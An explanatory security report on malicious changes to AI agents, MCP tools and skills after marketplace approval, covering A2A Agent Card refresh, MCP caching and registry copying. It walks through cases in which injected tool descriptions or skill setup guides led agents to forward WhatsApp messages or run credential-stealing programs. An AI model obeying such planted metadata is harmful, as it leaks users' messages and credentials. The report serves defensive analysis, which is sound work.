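# AI Agents That Turn Malicious After Approval: Changed Metadata in Agent Marketplaces

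## How agents are listed, approved and called

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by calling other software. That software can include other companies' agents, which customers find through online marketplaces. A marketplace normally reviews an agent before listing it, but the operator still controls the agent afterwards and can rewrite its description, move it to another server, or change what it does with the data it receives. Security researchers call a malicious change after approval a *rug pull*. The customer may not notice the change, because the software that calls the agent can fetch the new description automatically and act on it without asking anyone.

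A company that runs a hotel-booking agent may want other firms' AI assistants to send it customers. The customer's assistant is the *host agent*, which serves the user, chooses other agents or tools, and passes work to them. The booking agent is a *remote agent*. The host reaches it over a network on its provider's server, so the host can't inspect its code or prevent it from changing. A *marketplace* is a catalogue where customers find and adopt agents, tools or skills, and the *registry* is its underlying database.

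The two agents need a common protocol, and one widely supported choice is Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard that Google published in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August. A2A is still little used on the open internet. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) reports a scan of 36.1 million domains that collected 310 published agent descriptions. Such a scan misses agents in private company catalogues, so it probably understates business use.

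### The Agent Card

The provider first writes an *Agent Card*, a JSON file (structured text with named fields) that describes the agent's identity, abilities, address and login requirements. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines fourteen fields, eight of them required. The last column of the table below shows which fields Guirao Aguilera and colleagues marked as holding natural language for a model to read.

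| Field | What the hotel agent's provider puts there | Required | Free text read by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `name` | A readable name, such as "Hotel Booking Agent" | Yes | **Yes** |
| `description` | What the agent is for | Yes | **Yes** |
| `skills` | One entry per ability (search, book, cancel), with a name, a description, keywords and optional sample requests | Yes | **Yes** |
| `provider` | The company's name and website | No | **Yes** |
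| `supportedInterfaces` | The *endpoints*, meaning the server addresses that accept work, in order of preference | Yes | No |
| `version` | The agent's version number | Yes | No |
| `capabilities` | Technical options, such as streaming of partial results | Yes | No |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | The formats the agent takes in and gives back | Yes | No |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | How a caller must log in | No | No |
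| `signatures` | Cryptographic signatures over the card | No | No |
| `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | Links to documentation and to an icon | No | No |

The split in the last column is approximate, because the specification also allows human-readable descriptions inside `capabilities`, where a provider explains any protocol extensions, and inside `securitySchemes`. A host that pastes the whole card into a prompt exposes its model to those strings too, so how much of the card counts as "text" depends on how developers built the host. Trimming the card gives limited protection, because the five-field version described on Google Cloud's *AgentCard* reference page still includes `name`, `description` and `skills`.

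Those fields help a provider get work. Ghumare compares the sample requests to product copy and points out that a routing agent reads `skills` when deciding whether to send any work. An honest provider therefore has good reason to write the fields persuasively.

### From upload to listing

A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways for a host to obtain an agent's card. The host can fetch it from a standard path on the provider's domain, query a curated registry or marketplace, or use details that a developer has entered by hand. A2A does not prescribe a standard interface for registries, so each marketplace works in its own way.

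For example, *A developer's guide to publishing agents in Gemini Enterprise* (Walia and Dantas, 2026) describes Google's listing process from the seller's side. The booking company uploads its card to Google's cloud storage, sets a price and connects its billing. Google then reviews the agent's functionality, security and pricing model before publishing the listing. If the card fails Google Cloud's validation, the listing can't be published. The agent runs in the provider's own cloud project throughout.

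The customer's billing administrator subscribes to the agent. Another administrator registers it in the host, Google's workplace AI application Gemini Enterprise, and decides which employees may use it. The first time an employee calls the agent, the application prompts them to log in to the booking company's system and authorise the agent to act for them. Once the employee agrees, Google's reviewers, both administrators and the employee have each approved the agent based on what they could see at the time.

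### From listing to call

The test-equipment company Keysight built a hotel-booking system of this kind for a security experiment, and the company's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes how the host works. The host retrieves and stores the cards of all its remote agents before any user makes a request. It does this at start-up or at regular intervals, and the repeated fetching is called *synchronisation*.

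A user then asks for a room and supplies a name, a city, dates and payment details. The host assembles a prompt for its language model out of these parts:

- the host's standing instructions and the user's request
- the full set of stored Agent Cards
- a list of the tools that the host can run

The model answers with a plan that names the agent to use and the steps to take, and the host's ordinary software executes it. Besides delegating to agents, the model in Keysight's system had tools to make the host send data to an outside web address or run Python code.

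Keysight's host was a test rig, and other hosts may pass less information to their models. But Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe the same step in A2A generally, in which the host places a card's free text in the model's context window (the text the model works from) and decides whether to call the agent, with no human review in between. The provider's words therefore reach the model alongside the user's request, before the remote agent has done any work.

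If the model picks the booking agent, the host sends a message to an endpoint from the card. The remote agent can open a task, report states such as "working" or "completed", and return a result, here a booking confirmation. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, meaning the protocol gives the host no access to the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

### Tools and skills

Much of what researchers know about changes after approval comes from two neighbouring kinds of component. One is the tool that an agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. An agent delegates a whole job over A2A, whereas over MCP it typically calls a single function on a server. The server publishes a *tool definition* for each function, and its core is a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the values that the caller must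 supply. A hotel search tool might have this one:

```json
{
  "name": "search_hotels",
  "description": "Find hotels with free rooms in a city",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city":     { "type": "string", "description": "City name" },
      "check_in": { "type": "string", "description": "Arrival date" }
    },
    "required": ["city", "check_in"]
  }
}
```

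The definition serves the same purpose as the card in A2A. A model reads the definition to decide whether and how to call the tool, and the input schema also contains free text in the description of each value. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model may discover and invoke them automatically. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to refuse a call. It also states that the set of tools on a server may change over time.

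The other component is the *skill*, a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads to perform a kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder with a main text file that opens with a name and a description. At start-up the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt. It reads the rest of the file only when a task seems to call for it, and may then open other files or run scripts from the folder. (The `skills` field of an Agent Card is different, as its entries only advertise what a remote agent can do.) Anthropic advises users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit anything less trusted by reading the files in the folder, which customers can do because they have the files.

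All this published description of an agent, tool or skill is its *metadata*, as distinct from its code.

### What vetting examines

*Vetting* is the review that an agent, tool or skill passes before a marketplace lists it or a customer approves it. Its depth varies widely. The A2A Registry, a community directory, registers any live agent with a valid card at the standard path, on the principle "We trust the agent card." The MCP Registry, a central catalogue of MCP servers, checks who is publishing. According to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025), publishers must log in through the code-hosting site GitHub and must prove control of a web domain to use a name based on it. The registry holds only metadata and leaves the safety of the code to the package registries that distribute it.

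OpenAI looks harder at the MCP servers behind plugins for ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the publisher must first verify a personal or business identity. OpenAI then connects to the server and stores the metadata that it finds there, including each tool's name, description and schemas. The common reasons for rejection give a fair picture of what reviewers test:

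- The server is unreachable, or the login details for the demonstration account fail.
- The publisher's own test cases produce wrong results.
- The tools return personal data that the privacy policy does not mention.
- A label is false, for instance when a tool marked as read-only can in fact send messages or delete records.

Such a review can catch careless publishers and many dishonest ones. For a remote service, though, reviewers only read the published text and watch how the server answers some requests, and the server can answer differently later. According to OpenAI's documentation, the company retains "the definition, not a copy of your server implementation", and changes on the server take effect before any scan can discover or approve them. OpenAI does rescan published tools from time to time, which helps catch later changes to definitions. A publisher can still change what the server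 does behind an unchanged definition without submitting a new version, as long as the change respects the published contract, and the publisher is responsible for making sure it does.

Approval therefore covers only the text and the few answers observed at the time of review, while customers later use a running service.

### Who can turn an approved agent malicious

A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victim through a supplier or component that the victim already trusts, so the attacker does not have to break into the victim's own systems. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) treats supply-chain integrity as one of the main classes of threat to A2A, MCP and two similar protocols. It also assesses risk separately for the creation, operation and update of a system. A rug pull happens in the update phase, after the checks at creation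 are complete.

Software developers' standard defence against supply-chain attacks depends on having the files. Installing a package puts a copy on the customer's machine. The customer can compute a fingerprint of that copy, a short code that changes if the contents change, and refuse any version that does not match. If the publisher later turns malicious, the old copy keeps running as before, and the new code harms only customers who update. Skills on a user's disk work this way, as do some marketplace agents. Google Cloud, for example, also lets vendors sell an agent as a containerised application that customers run on their own computers.

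The hotel-booking agent offers no such copy. The customer can save its card and insist that the card never change, but the endpoint in that card leads to whatever the operator is currently running, so the agent's behaviour can change without the customer receiving an update. An installed package has the same exposure wherever it calls an outside service.

A provider may plan the attack before listing the agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe an attacker who registers a domain and publishes a malicious agent card from the outset, which is cheap and requires no break-in. A more patient attacker publishes an honest card and runs an honest service until the agent has passed vetting and gathered users, then turns it malicious, so reviewers have nothing to find. Verifying the provider's identity may deter some attackers and help investigators afterwards.

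**An intruder can take over an honest provider** by compromising its domain and replacing its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues rate this attack as more severe than one by a malicious newcomer, partly because it subverts every form of trust the provider had earned, including allowlists and manual vetting. The provider is also a victim, so it has a reason to raise the alarm and restore the old card once it notices.

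**A new owner** can also take control of a listed agent, a case that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues' two scenarios leave out. Someone who buys the booking company, or just the agent and its domain, inherits the listing and its users. There is no break-in to detect and no wronged provider to complain. The sale can include the accounts and the keys for signing cards. If the company keeps its name and domain, it may well pass a new identity check.

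## What can change after approval, and the recorded cases

*ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) defines a rug pull as a malicious change by a provider to what an approved tool does, which data it reaches or which permissions it needs, without a new request for the user's consent. ETDI is also the name of the defence the paper proposes, an extension of MCP built on signed and versioned tool definitions. The security company Invariant Labs used the term more narrowly in its earlier *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025), applying it to a server that changes a tool's description after approval. Invariant Labs compared this to a known problem on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalogue of Python software, where attackers have uploaded packages and added harmful code later.

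The broader definition fits the recorded cases better, because attackers have turned tools malicious without changing their descriptions. It still excludes tools that were already malicious when approved, which a better review could have caught.

Most changes are harmless. The hotel-booking company will fix bugs, add cities and move to cheaper hosting. *Drift* is the neutral term for any difference between what a customer approved and what the provider now serves. Software can often detect drift, but someone still has to decide whether the new version is malicious, and the evidence for that depends on what the provider changed.

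### A changed description or schema

A reviewer reads and approves the booking agent's card or the definition of a hotel search tool. Later, the provider serves different text from the same address. This is the easiest kind of change to detect, because anyone who saved the approved text can compare it with the new text. A customer without a saved copy cannot tell that the text has changed.

The input schema deserves as much attention as the description. Suppose `search_hotels`, which used to ask for a city and an arrival date, gains a required field for the guest's passport number. The host's model will try to fill the field from the conversation or from files it can reach, and the provider will receive any number it enters. The attacker doesn't need to hide an instruction in the text. Some hotels do need passport numbers, so a reviewer has to decide whether a search requires one.

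Invariant Labs demonstrated a changed description on 7 April 2025, six days after its notification. In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the test application had two MCP servers connected to it. One was a trusted server that could read and send the user's WhatsApp messages. The other belonged to the researchers and offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The attack had four steps:

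1. On first launch, the researchers' server published an innocuous description, and the user approved the tool.
2. On the second launch, the server published a new description under the same tool name. The new text contained instructions about the WhatsApp tool.
3. The application loaded the new description without announcing the change or asking for approval again.
4. When the user next sent a WhatsApp message, the agent sent it to the researchers' number instead, along with the chat history that the agent had already loaded.

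The fact-of-the-day tool's description was enough for the attack to work, because the model reads the descriptions of all connected tools together. The agent did not have to call the tool, so isolating the malicious server's code would not have stopped the attack. WhatsApp's encryption did not stop it either, because the agent sent the stolen messages through the user's own account.

The researchers ran the attack in Cursor, an AI code editor that asked for confirmation before each tool call, so the user had one chance to stop the theft. But the confirmation dialog showed only a phone number and what looked like a one-word greeting. The rest of the message was out of view to the right, and the dialog hid its scrollbar. A user in a hurry would probably have approved the call.

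The researchers ran this experiment on their own set-up, reported no success rate over repeated trials, and advertised their company's security products in the same post. Models and applications have also changed a great deal since April 2025. Still, the demonstration showed that approval in that application applied to the tool rather than to the text the user had read.

Invariant Labs also pointed out that such a server can show the malicious description only for a short period or only to a particular group of users. A marketplace that rescans the server might then receive the clean description while a targeted customer receives the malicious one. Detecting this requires comparing the description the customer's host received with the one the customer approved.

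### A changed endpoint or login setting

When reviewers test the booking agent, they send requests to the endpoint in its card. If the provider later changes that endpoint, hosts will send guests' names and payment details to a server that no reviewer has tested. A card lists its endpoints in order of preference, so an attacker could put a new address at the top and leave the reviewed one below it. Anyone who retested the old address would find it working normally.

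The login settings are just as sensitive because they can include the web address where a user grants the agent access to an account. An attacker who edits them could send employees to a fake login page or ask for wider permissions than the administrators approved.

A field-by-field comparison of the old and new cards shows both changes. A scanner that looks for suspicious language will probably miss them, because a web address contains no instructions. The comparison can't show whether a change is malicious, since companies also change hosting and login providers for ordinary reasons. A new endpoint on an unfamiliar domain is more worrying than one on the provider's existing domain, but the existing domain is little reassurance if an intruder controls it.

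A provider can also move the service to another machine without editing the card. The domain name system translates a name into the numerical address of a server, and the domain's owner can change that address at any time. The customer is then in the same position as if the provider had replaced the program on the original server.

### New versions of packages and skills

Anyone who has the files for both the reviewed version and a later version of a package or skill can compare them to find what the publisher changed.

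**In September 2025, a developer used a new version of a package called postmark-mcp to steal email.** The package let AI assistants send messages through the email service Postmark. The developer had copied legitimate code that Postmark published on GitHub and released it under the same name on npm, the main public catalogue of JavaScript packages. According to Paubox, Postmark said it had no connection with the npm package.

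The security company Koi, which exposed the theft, found that the first fifteen versions did only what they were advertised to do. Version 1.0.16 added a single line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to the developer, including invoices, internal memos and password-reset messages. The assistant detected no problem because each email still reached its intended recipient.

Koi's automated monitoring flagged the new version's behaviour, and the company's researchers then read the code and asked the developer for an explanation. The developer did not reply but deleted the package from npm, which left the copies on customers' machines still running. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software security problems, also records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16.

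Accounts of the timing differ. Koi described a tool that can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious, but Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September and the malicious version to two days later. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* also dates the malicious version to 17 September. It puts total downloads before removal at just over 1,643, while Koi counted about 1,500 a week. These figures fit together best if the package was only about a week old, so it was probably clean for days rather than months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release.

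The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen each day. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, which gave about 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi called this guesswork. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, because one firm may download a package many times and automated systems download packages that nobody uses.

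The theft also shows a limit of monitoring metadata. Koi reported that only the blind-copy line changed in version 1.0.16, so the description that the assistant's model read was the same as before. Comparing tool definitions would therefore have missed the change, while comparing the package files would have revealed it.

An earlier case involved a browser extension whose publisher was itself a victim. On 24 December 2024 an attacker tricked an employee of the data-security company Cyberhaven into granting access to the company's Chrome Web Store account. The attacker then published a malicious version of Cyberhaven's extension under the same name and publisher. It passed the store's review, and browsers installed it automatically. Cyberhaven discovered and removed it about a day after its release.

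**In July 2026 an attacker turned a family of cloned skills malicious.** The originals belonged to Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and the clones appeared on skills.sh, a public registry of skills that the software company Vercel runs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign day by day:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker registered a look-alike domain and GitHub organisation, and copied Paperclip's entire source code. |
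| 5 July | The registry showed the first installs. The skill files were still exact copies of the originals. |
| 6 July | The attacker added malicious code to the Paperclip program in the same repository, but left the skill files clean. |
| 11 July | The attacker added a setup guide in seven places. It told agents to download and run a program that stole credentials. |
| 30 July | The attacker added another trigger, which ran when someone installed Paperclip from the cloned repository. |
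| 1–2 August | Zenity Labs found the skills and reported them. GitHub and Vercel removed them within 12 hours. |

The program searched more than 100 locations where developers keep SSH keys (used to log in to servers), cloud and database passwords, and access tokens for publishing software, and it sent whatever it found to the attacker's server. The stolen credentials could have given the attacker access to much more than the infected computer.

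The attacker took advantage of the way agents load skills in stages. The main file of each skill described ordinary tasks. The harmful command was in the separate setup guide, which an agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Some of the skills didn't contain the command but referred the agent to another skill, which led to the guide. A reviewer who read only the main file would have found nothing wrong, even after 11 July.

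The same attacker also uploaded related malware to PyPI, on 13 and 20 July. Security researchers found the first package in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the skills stayed malicious for three weeks. One likely reason for the difference is that the PyPI packages contained the credential-stealing code, whereas the skills contained instructions to fetch it from elsewhere. PyPI also has an established group of people and automated tools that check new uploads for malware. In a press release about its wider research, Zenity (2026) describes another malicious skill that went undetected for several months and gathered more than 250,000 installs, though the company does not say that it changed after listing.

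Zenity Labs found the Paperclip clones while preparing a talk for the Black Hat security conference. Its researchers ran a large batch of skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a live agent follows each skill's instructions and the researchers record what happens. They saw the clones collect credentials and traced the program back to the attacker's server.

By 2 August, the registry had counted more than 1.7 million installs across several skills in the family. Many of these skills refer to one another and came from the same repository, so one user could account for many installs, and Zenity Labs stresses that the total is not a count of people. The number of people who lost credentials is unknown.

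The skills described in The Next Web's *Malicious AI 'skills' turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* were clean for only six days, from 5 July until they turned malicious on 11 July. That day, the registry's trending list showed 46,600 installs across six of them over the previous 24 hours. Even if they had gained that many every day since 5 July, most of the 1.7 million would have come after the change. The clean start may therefore have helped more with passing early checks than with building a reputation, though the article credits the campaign's success to the attacker's patience in letting downloads accumulate.

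Zenity sells security products for AI agents and used the discovery to promote a new scanning service, but its account is not the only evidence for the main facts. GitHub and Vercel acted on the report within hours, and archived copies of the registry's pages show the skills trending. The removal did not affect copies that users had already installed or copies in other repositories.

### Changed content behind a link

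The credential-stealing program in the Paperclip case was on the attacker's server, and the skill contained only a command to fetch it, so the attacker could have replaced the program at any time without editing the skill again. An attacker can also submit a skill with nothing harmful in it, then change only the page it links to. The approved files stay identical, so their fingerprint still matches. Someone who saved the earlier page, or who records what the agent fetches, can see the change.

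The security firm AIR demonstrated this in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) describes a skill that AIR said would build a marketing web page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, the site's form of public endorsement. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so the new skill could benefit from the collection's reputation. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

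The skill told the agent to follow the Stitch documentation at a web address that AIR owned, with a domain that resembled the product's name. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those that skills.sh uses, examined the submitted files and marked the skill as safe. Once enough people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

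Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the skill file, which was still on GitHub on 23 September, three months after AIR published its findings. Hoppe found no malicious line in it. The file's instructions were to treat the documentation as authoritative, install anything that was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would give much the same guidance for new, fast-changing software. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer would have to know where Google hosts Stitch to notice.

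Stricter wording rules would not have solved the problem, because the scanner would also have rejected many honest skills. A reviewer could have done better by checking who owned the linked domain. But the owner of a genuine documentation site, or an intruder, can also change its content.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. It counted them from the email addresses the script sent back. The Hacker News cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and that AIR used the same write-up to promote a managed skill marketplace it was launching. Hoppe reports AIR's claim that the experiment took less than an hour to prepare. The method is plausible whatever the true number, because the scanners checked only the submitted files.

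AIR's test was a demonstration, but unlike Invariant Labs, AIR ran its script on the computers of people who had installed what they took for a useful tool. A criminal with the same access could have read files or reached internal company systems, as far as each agent's permissions allowed. According to The Hacker News, real attackers had already spent months submitting clean skills and hosting the harmful part on a site that the agent visits during installation. Anthropic's documentation warns about skills that fetch outside content because that content can change after vetting.

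Someone with no connection to a skill's author may change the content it links to. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found some placeholder domains, which authors typically write into files as examples, redirecting visitors to scams. The domains appeared in 349 skills and in 359,000 files on GitHub. The redirects were cloaked, meaning that only some visitors saw them, so a reviewer who opened the link might have seen nothing suspicious. If a skill passed review before its placeholder domain began to redirect, it became more dangerous without any action by its author.

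Marketplace listings that point to GitHub can have the same problem. If a GitHub user changes their username, an attacker can sometimes claim the old name and recreate the repository under it. The marketplace's link still works, but new customers download the attacker's files. Their first installation is malicious, even though the marketplace reviewed a harmless skill at that address.

### Changed behaviour behind the same description

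A remote agent's operator can also change the program on the server without changing any published field. For example, the booking agent might start selling each guest's name and payment details while still booking their rooms.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical tool called Daily Wallpaper. The user approves version 1.0, which requests only internet access and permission to change the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the program to also search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the matching files. The provider keeps the version number at 1.0, so the user's software doesn't prompt for a new approval.

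The example requires a tool that can reach the user's files, usually because part of it runs on the user's computer. A remote agent normally receives only what the host sends. That limits the damage, but a booking agent needs names, dates and payment details to do its job, so its operator could misuse them without asking for anything new.

Some changes in behaviour are visible from outside. The agent may quote inflated prices, ask for information it never needed before, or return text that contains instructions for the host. A customer who repeats the reviewers' tests might catch any of these. An agent that silently copies the data it receives is much harder to catch, because its answers stay the same.

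The postmark-mcp theft illustrates how much detection depends on having the code. Koi could find the added line because npm distributed the package publicly. If the developer had run the same tool as a hosted service, Koi would have had no new version to flag and no code to read. The blind copies might still have appeared in customers' email logs, since the messages went out through the customers' own Postmark accounts. An agent that copied data into its operator's database would leave no such trace on the customer's side.

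The attacks and demonstrations above all involved packages, tools, skills or a browser extension, and none involved a remote agent whose Agent Card changed after approval. The concern about Agent Cards therefore rests on how A2A works and on what attackers have done with related software. These are good reasons to expect such attacks, but they don't show how common the attacks are.

Public evidence would also be hard to find. Few providers publish Agent Cards on the open internet, so an attacker looking for many victims has better targets among skills and packages. Investigators of the Paperclip campaign could consult GitHub's dated history of edits to the files, but A2A does not require anyone to keep a comparable public history of a card or the program behind it. A customer who suspects a change may have only the copy that their own host saved.

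The table sets out the five kinds of change and the evidence that each leaves behind.

| What changes | What the reviewer saw | What is different later | Where the difference is visible | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Description or schema** | The text and input fields served at the time | The wording, or the data that the tool asks for | In the card or tool definition, next to a saved copy | Invariant Labs' fact-of-the-day tool, April 2025 (demonstration) |
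| **Endpoint or login settings** | A server and a login process that worked as described | The server that receives the data, or the way users grant access | In the address and login fields of the card | No case among those above |
| **Package or skill version** | The files of one version | Code or instructions in a later version | In a comparison of the two sets of files | postmark-mcp, September 2025 (attack); Paperclip clones, July 2026 (attack) |
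| **Content behind a link** | The approved files, and perhaps the linked page | The page or program at the linked address | At that address, or in a record of what the agent fetched | AIR's Stitch skill, June 2026 (demonstration on real users) |
| **Behaviour behind unchanged metadata** | Correct answers to some test requests | The program on the provider's server | In later answers or signs of leaked data, and sometimes nowhere on the customer's side | Daily Wallpaper (hypothetical) |

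## How synchronisation brings a changed description into use

If the booking company moves to a new server, hosts that keep the old card can no longer book rooms. Hosts therefore fetch cards and tool definitions again from time to time, and A2A and MCP both have rules that make this efficient. A malicious change reaches hosts the same way as a legitimate update, and neither protocol requires anyone to approve either one first.

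### Refreshing an Agent Card

A2A relies on the caching rules of HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. For the booking agent's card, a refresh works like this:

1. The server sends the card with a lifetime (`max-age`) and an *ETag*, a short label for this version of the file. The host stores all three.
2. Until the lifetime ends, the host uses its stored card without contacting the server.
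3. The next time the host needs the card, it sends a conditional request that contains the stored ETag.
4. If the label still matches, the server answers "not modified" and sends no card. The host keeps its copy and the lifetime starts again. If the label doesn't match, the server sends the current card with a new ETag.
5. The host replaces the old card with the new one, and the next prompt that it builds contains the new text.

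The caching section of the A2A Protocol specification recommends these mechanisms but requires none of them. It covers how to fetch a card but not when to start using it, and it has no rule about renewed approval. A host therefore doesn't have to compare the new card with the approved one, keep the old one or notify the user. It can replace an approved card with a malicious one within minutes, or hold the new card for review, and comply with the specification either way.

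The provider's server chooses the ETag, so it is not a reliable safeguard. The specification suggests deriving it from the card's version number or from a fingerprint of the contents. If the server uses the version number and the provider rewrites the description without raising it, hosts that already have the card will receive "not modified" and keep the old text, while new customers download the new text under the same ETag. A malicious server can return any ETag. To find out whether the card has changed, a host has to compare the cards themselves or compute its own fingerprint.

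Developers often get their refresh behaviour from a library. The Rust A2A library a2a-rust reuses a card for 300 seconds by default. The first lookup after that downloads the card again and overwrites the stored copy without comparing the two. A developer who accepts these defaults gets automatic replacement as often as every five minutes without having chosen it. Another Rust library, a2a-protocol-client, stores the ETag and sends conditional requests, which mainly saves bandwidth. These two small libraries are too little evidence of what most hosts do.

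If a developer enters the card by hand, the host does not replace it automatically. The A2A Protocol's discovery guide lists this as a drawback because someone must reconfigure the host whenever the card changes, but a company worried about rug pulls may want that extra step.

### Change notices and cache lifetimes in MCP

An MCP host requests a server's list of tools with `tools/list`. The server can prompt the host to request the list again by sending a change notice or by setting an expiry time on the list.

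The notice is a message named `list_changed`. A server that supports these notices should send one when its tools change, but only to hosts that have opened a stream for them and opted in. The notice doesn't describe the change, so the host has to request the whole tool list again to get the new definitions.

The notice is a weak warning because it comes from the party that made the change. A malicious provider can leave it out, and an honest provider's software may fail to send it. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) describes a case in which MCP's official Python toolkit did not send the notice, so neither the host nor its model was alerted that a tool description had changed. Even without the notice, the host loads the new definition the next time it requests the tool list.

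The expiry time is newer. Since the protocol revision of 28 July 2026, servers must attach two fields to every complete tool list:

- `ttlMs` is the number of milliseconds for which the host may treat the list as fresh. A value of 300,000 means five minutes.
- `cacheScope` is either `"public"`, which lets a shared gateway store the list and serve it to any user, or `"private"`, which limits reuse to callers with the same authorisation.

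According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026), a list is fresh while `now < t_received + ttlMs`, where `t_received is when the host received the list and `ttlMs` is the list's lifetime in milliseconds. After that, the host should fetch a new list the next time it needs one, but should not use the lifetime as a timer for automatic background requests. A relevant change notice makes the stored list stale immediately, even if its lifetime has not ended.

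Both signals concern how likely the host's copy is to match the server's current list, and neither gives permission to use that list. A host can download an up-to-date set of definitions that nobody at the customer's company has read. The security advice in the Model Context Protocol's tools specification mostly concerns individual calls and doesn't call for new approval when a definition changes. Hosts rarely request it on their own. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found that none of the six clients whose behaviour it could determine asked for approval again after a tool's schema widened.

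*TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) proposed the two fields because many hosts and servers had trouble maintaining the long-lived connections that notices need. The proposal is modelled on web caching and the domain name system. The only danger its security section covers is that a faulty or malicious server could set an excessively long lifetime and leave hosts with an outdated list. McCaffrey rates this risk as minimal because hosts can ignore the lifetime and fetch the list again if they suspect a change.

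That judgement is too optimistic if an intruder takes over an honest server. An intruder who controlled the server for one hour could serve a malicious list with a lifetime of a month. Hosts that respect the lifetime would keep that list long after the provider had restored the legitimate one, with no particular sign of a problem. The provider could send a change notice, but only subscribed hosts would receive it. Hosts can limit the damage by setting a maximum lifetime. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* documents a cap of 24 hours in the official Python client, whereas A2A's caching section sets no maximum for cards.

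Shared caches can also widen the effect of a single download. If a company's gateway stores a malicious list marked `"public"`, it may serve that copy to every employee whose host connects through it. By default, the Python client keeps each user's stored lists separate, even when the server has marked them as public.

Taking a malicious server offline may not clear its text from hosts. The MCP specification lets a host keep using an expired tool list if the request for a new one fails. The host can't call tools on the offline server, but the malicious description in Invariant Labs' demonstration worked without any call to the tool it described. The Python client avoids this problem by returning an error instead of the expired list.

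### Registries that copy from one another

Many host applications find tools through a marketplace that copies its entries from another source. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes a chain in which publishers submit metadata to the official registry, marketplaces copy it and may add their own security checks, and hosts read the marketplaces' copies.

The official registry requires a unique version string for each publication, and an entry's metadata generally can't change once published. Someone who steals a publisher's account therefore can't quietly rewrite the version that a marketplace reviewed, but they can publish a new one. According to Model Context Protocol's versioning rules, the registry sorts versions by number to decide which to mark as "latest", but if a version string doesn't follow the usual numbered format, the registry always marks that version as latest.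 A marketplace or host that follows the "latest" label will pick up the new entry without anyone having reviewed it.

The fixed entry also covers much less than a customer might assume. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the entire registry in August 2026, which held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records. None of the records contained a tool definition, because the registry's format has no place for one. For a remote server, the record is mostly a name, a short description and an address. According to Model Context Protocol's *remote servers* page, the registry's check on the publisher does not cover that address. A new version of a trusted company's entry can therefore send hosts to a server on an unrelated domain.

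Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had more than one version, and found that 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same registry name. About 41% had made what Kraishan calls silent changes, in which the description or destination changes but the identifiers stay the same. Most of these changes were probably ordinary maintenance, and Kraishan did not contact any of the servers to see what they did. The figures measure how often a reviewer would have a change to examine, and are weak evidence of how often attacks occurred.

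Each copying step adds delay. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* says that marketplaces are expected to collect data about once an hour and can limit requests to entries updated since a given time. If a marketplace copies hourly and a host reads that marketplace once a day, a new version can take up to 25 hours to reach the host.

A remote server's tool definitions take a shorter route. The host gets them directly from the server, so a malicious definition can arrive within minutes while every registry entry stays the same. The official response to it has to travel the whole chain:

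1. Someone notices the malicious server and reports it.
2. The registry's maintainers set the entry's status to "deleted". They usually leave its metadata available to read.
3. Each marketplace copies the new status and decides whether to remove the server from its own index.
4. Each host that has already adopted the server removes it, or an administrator does.

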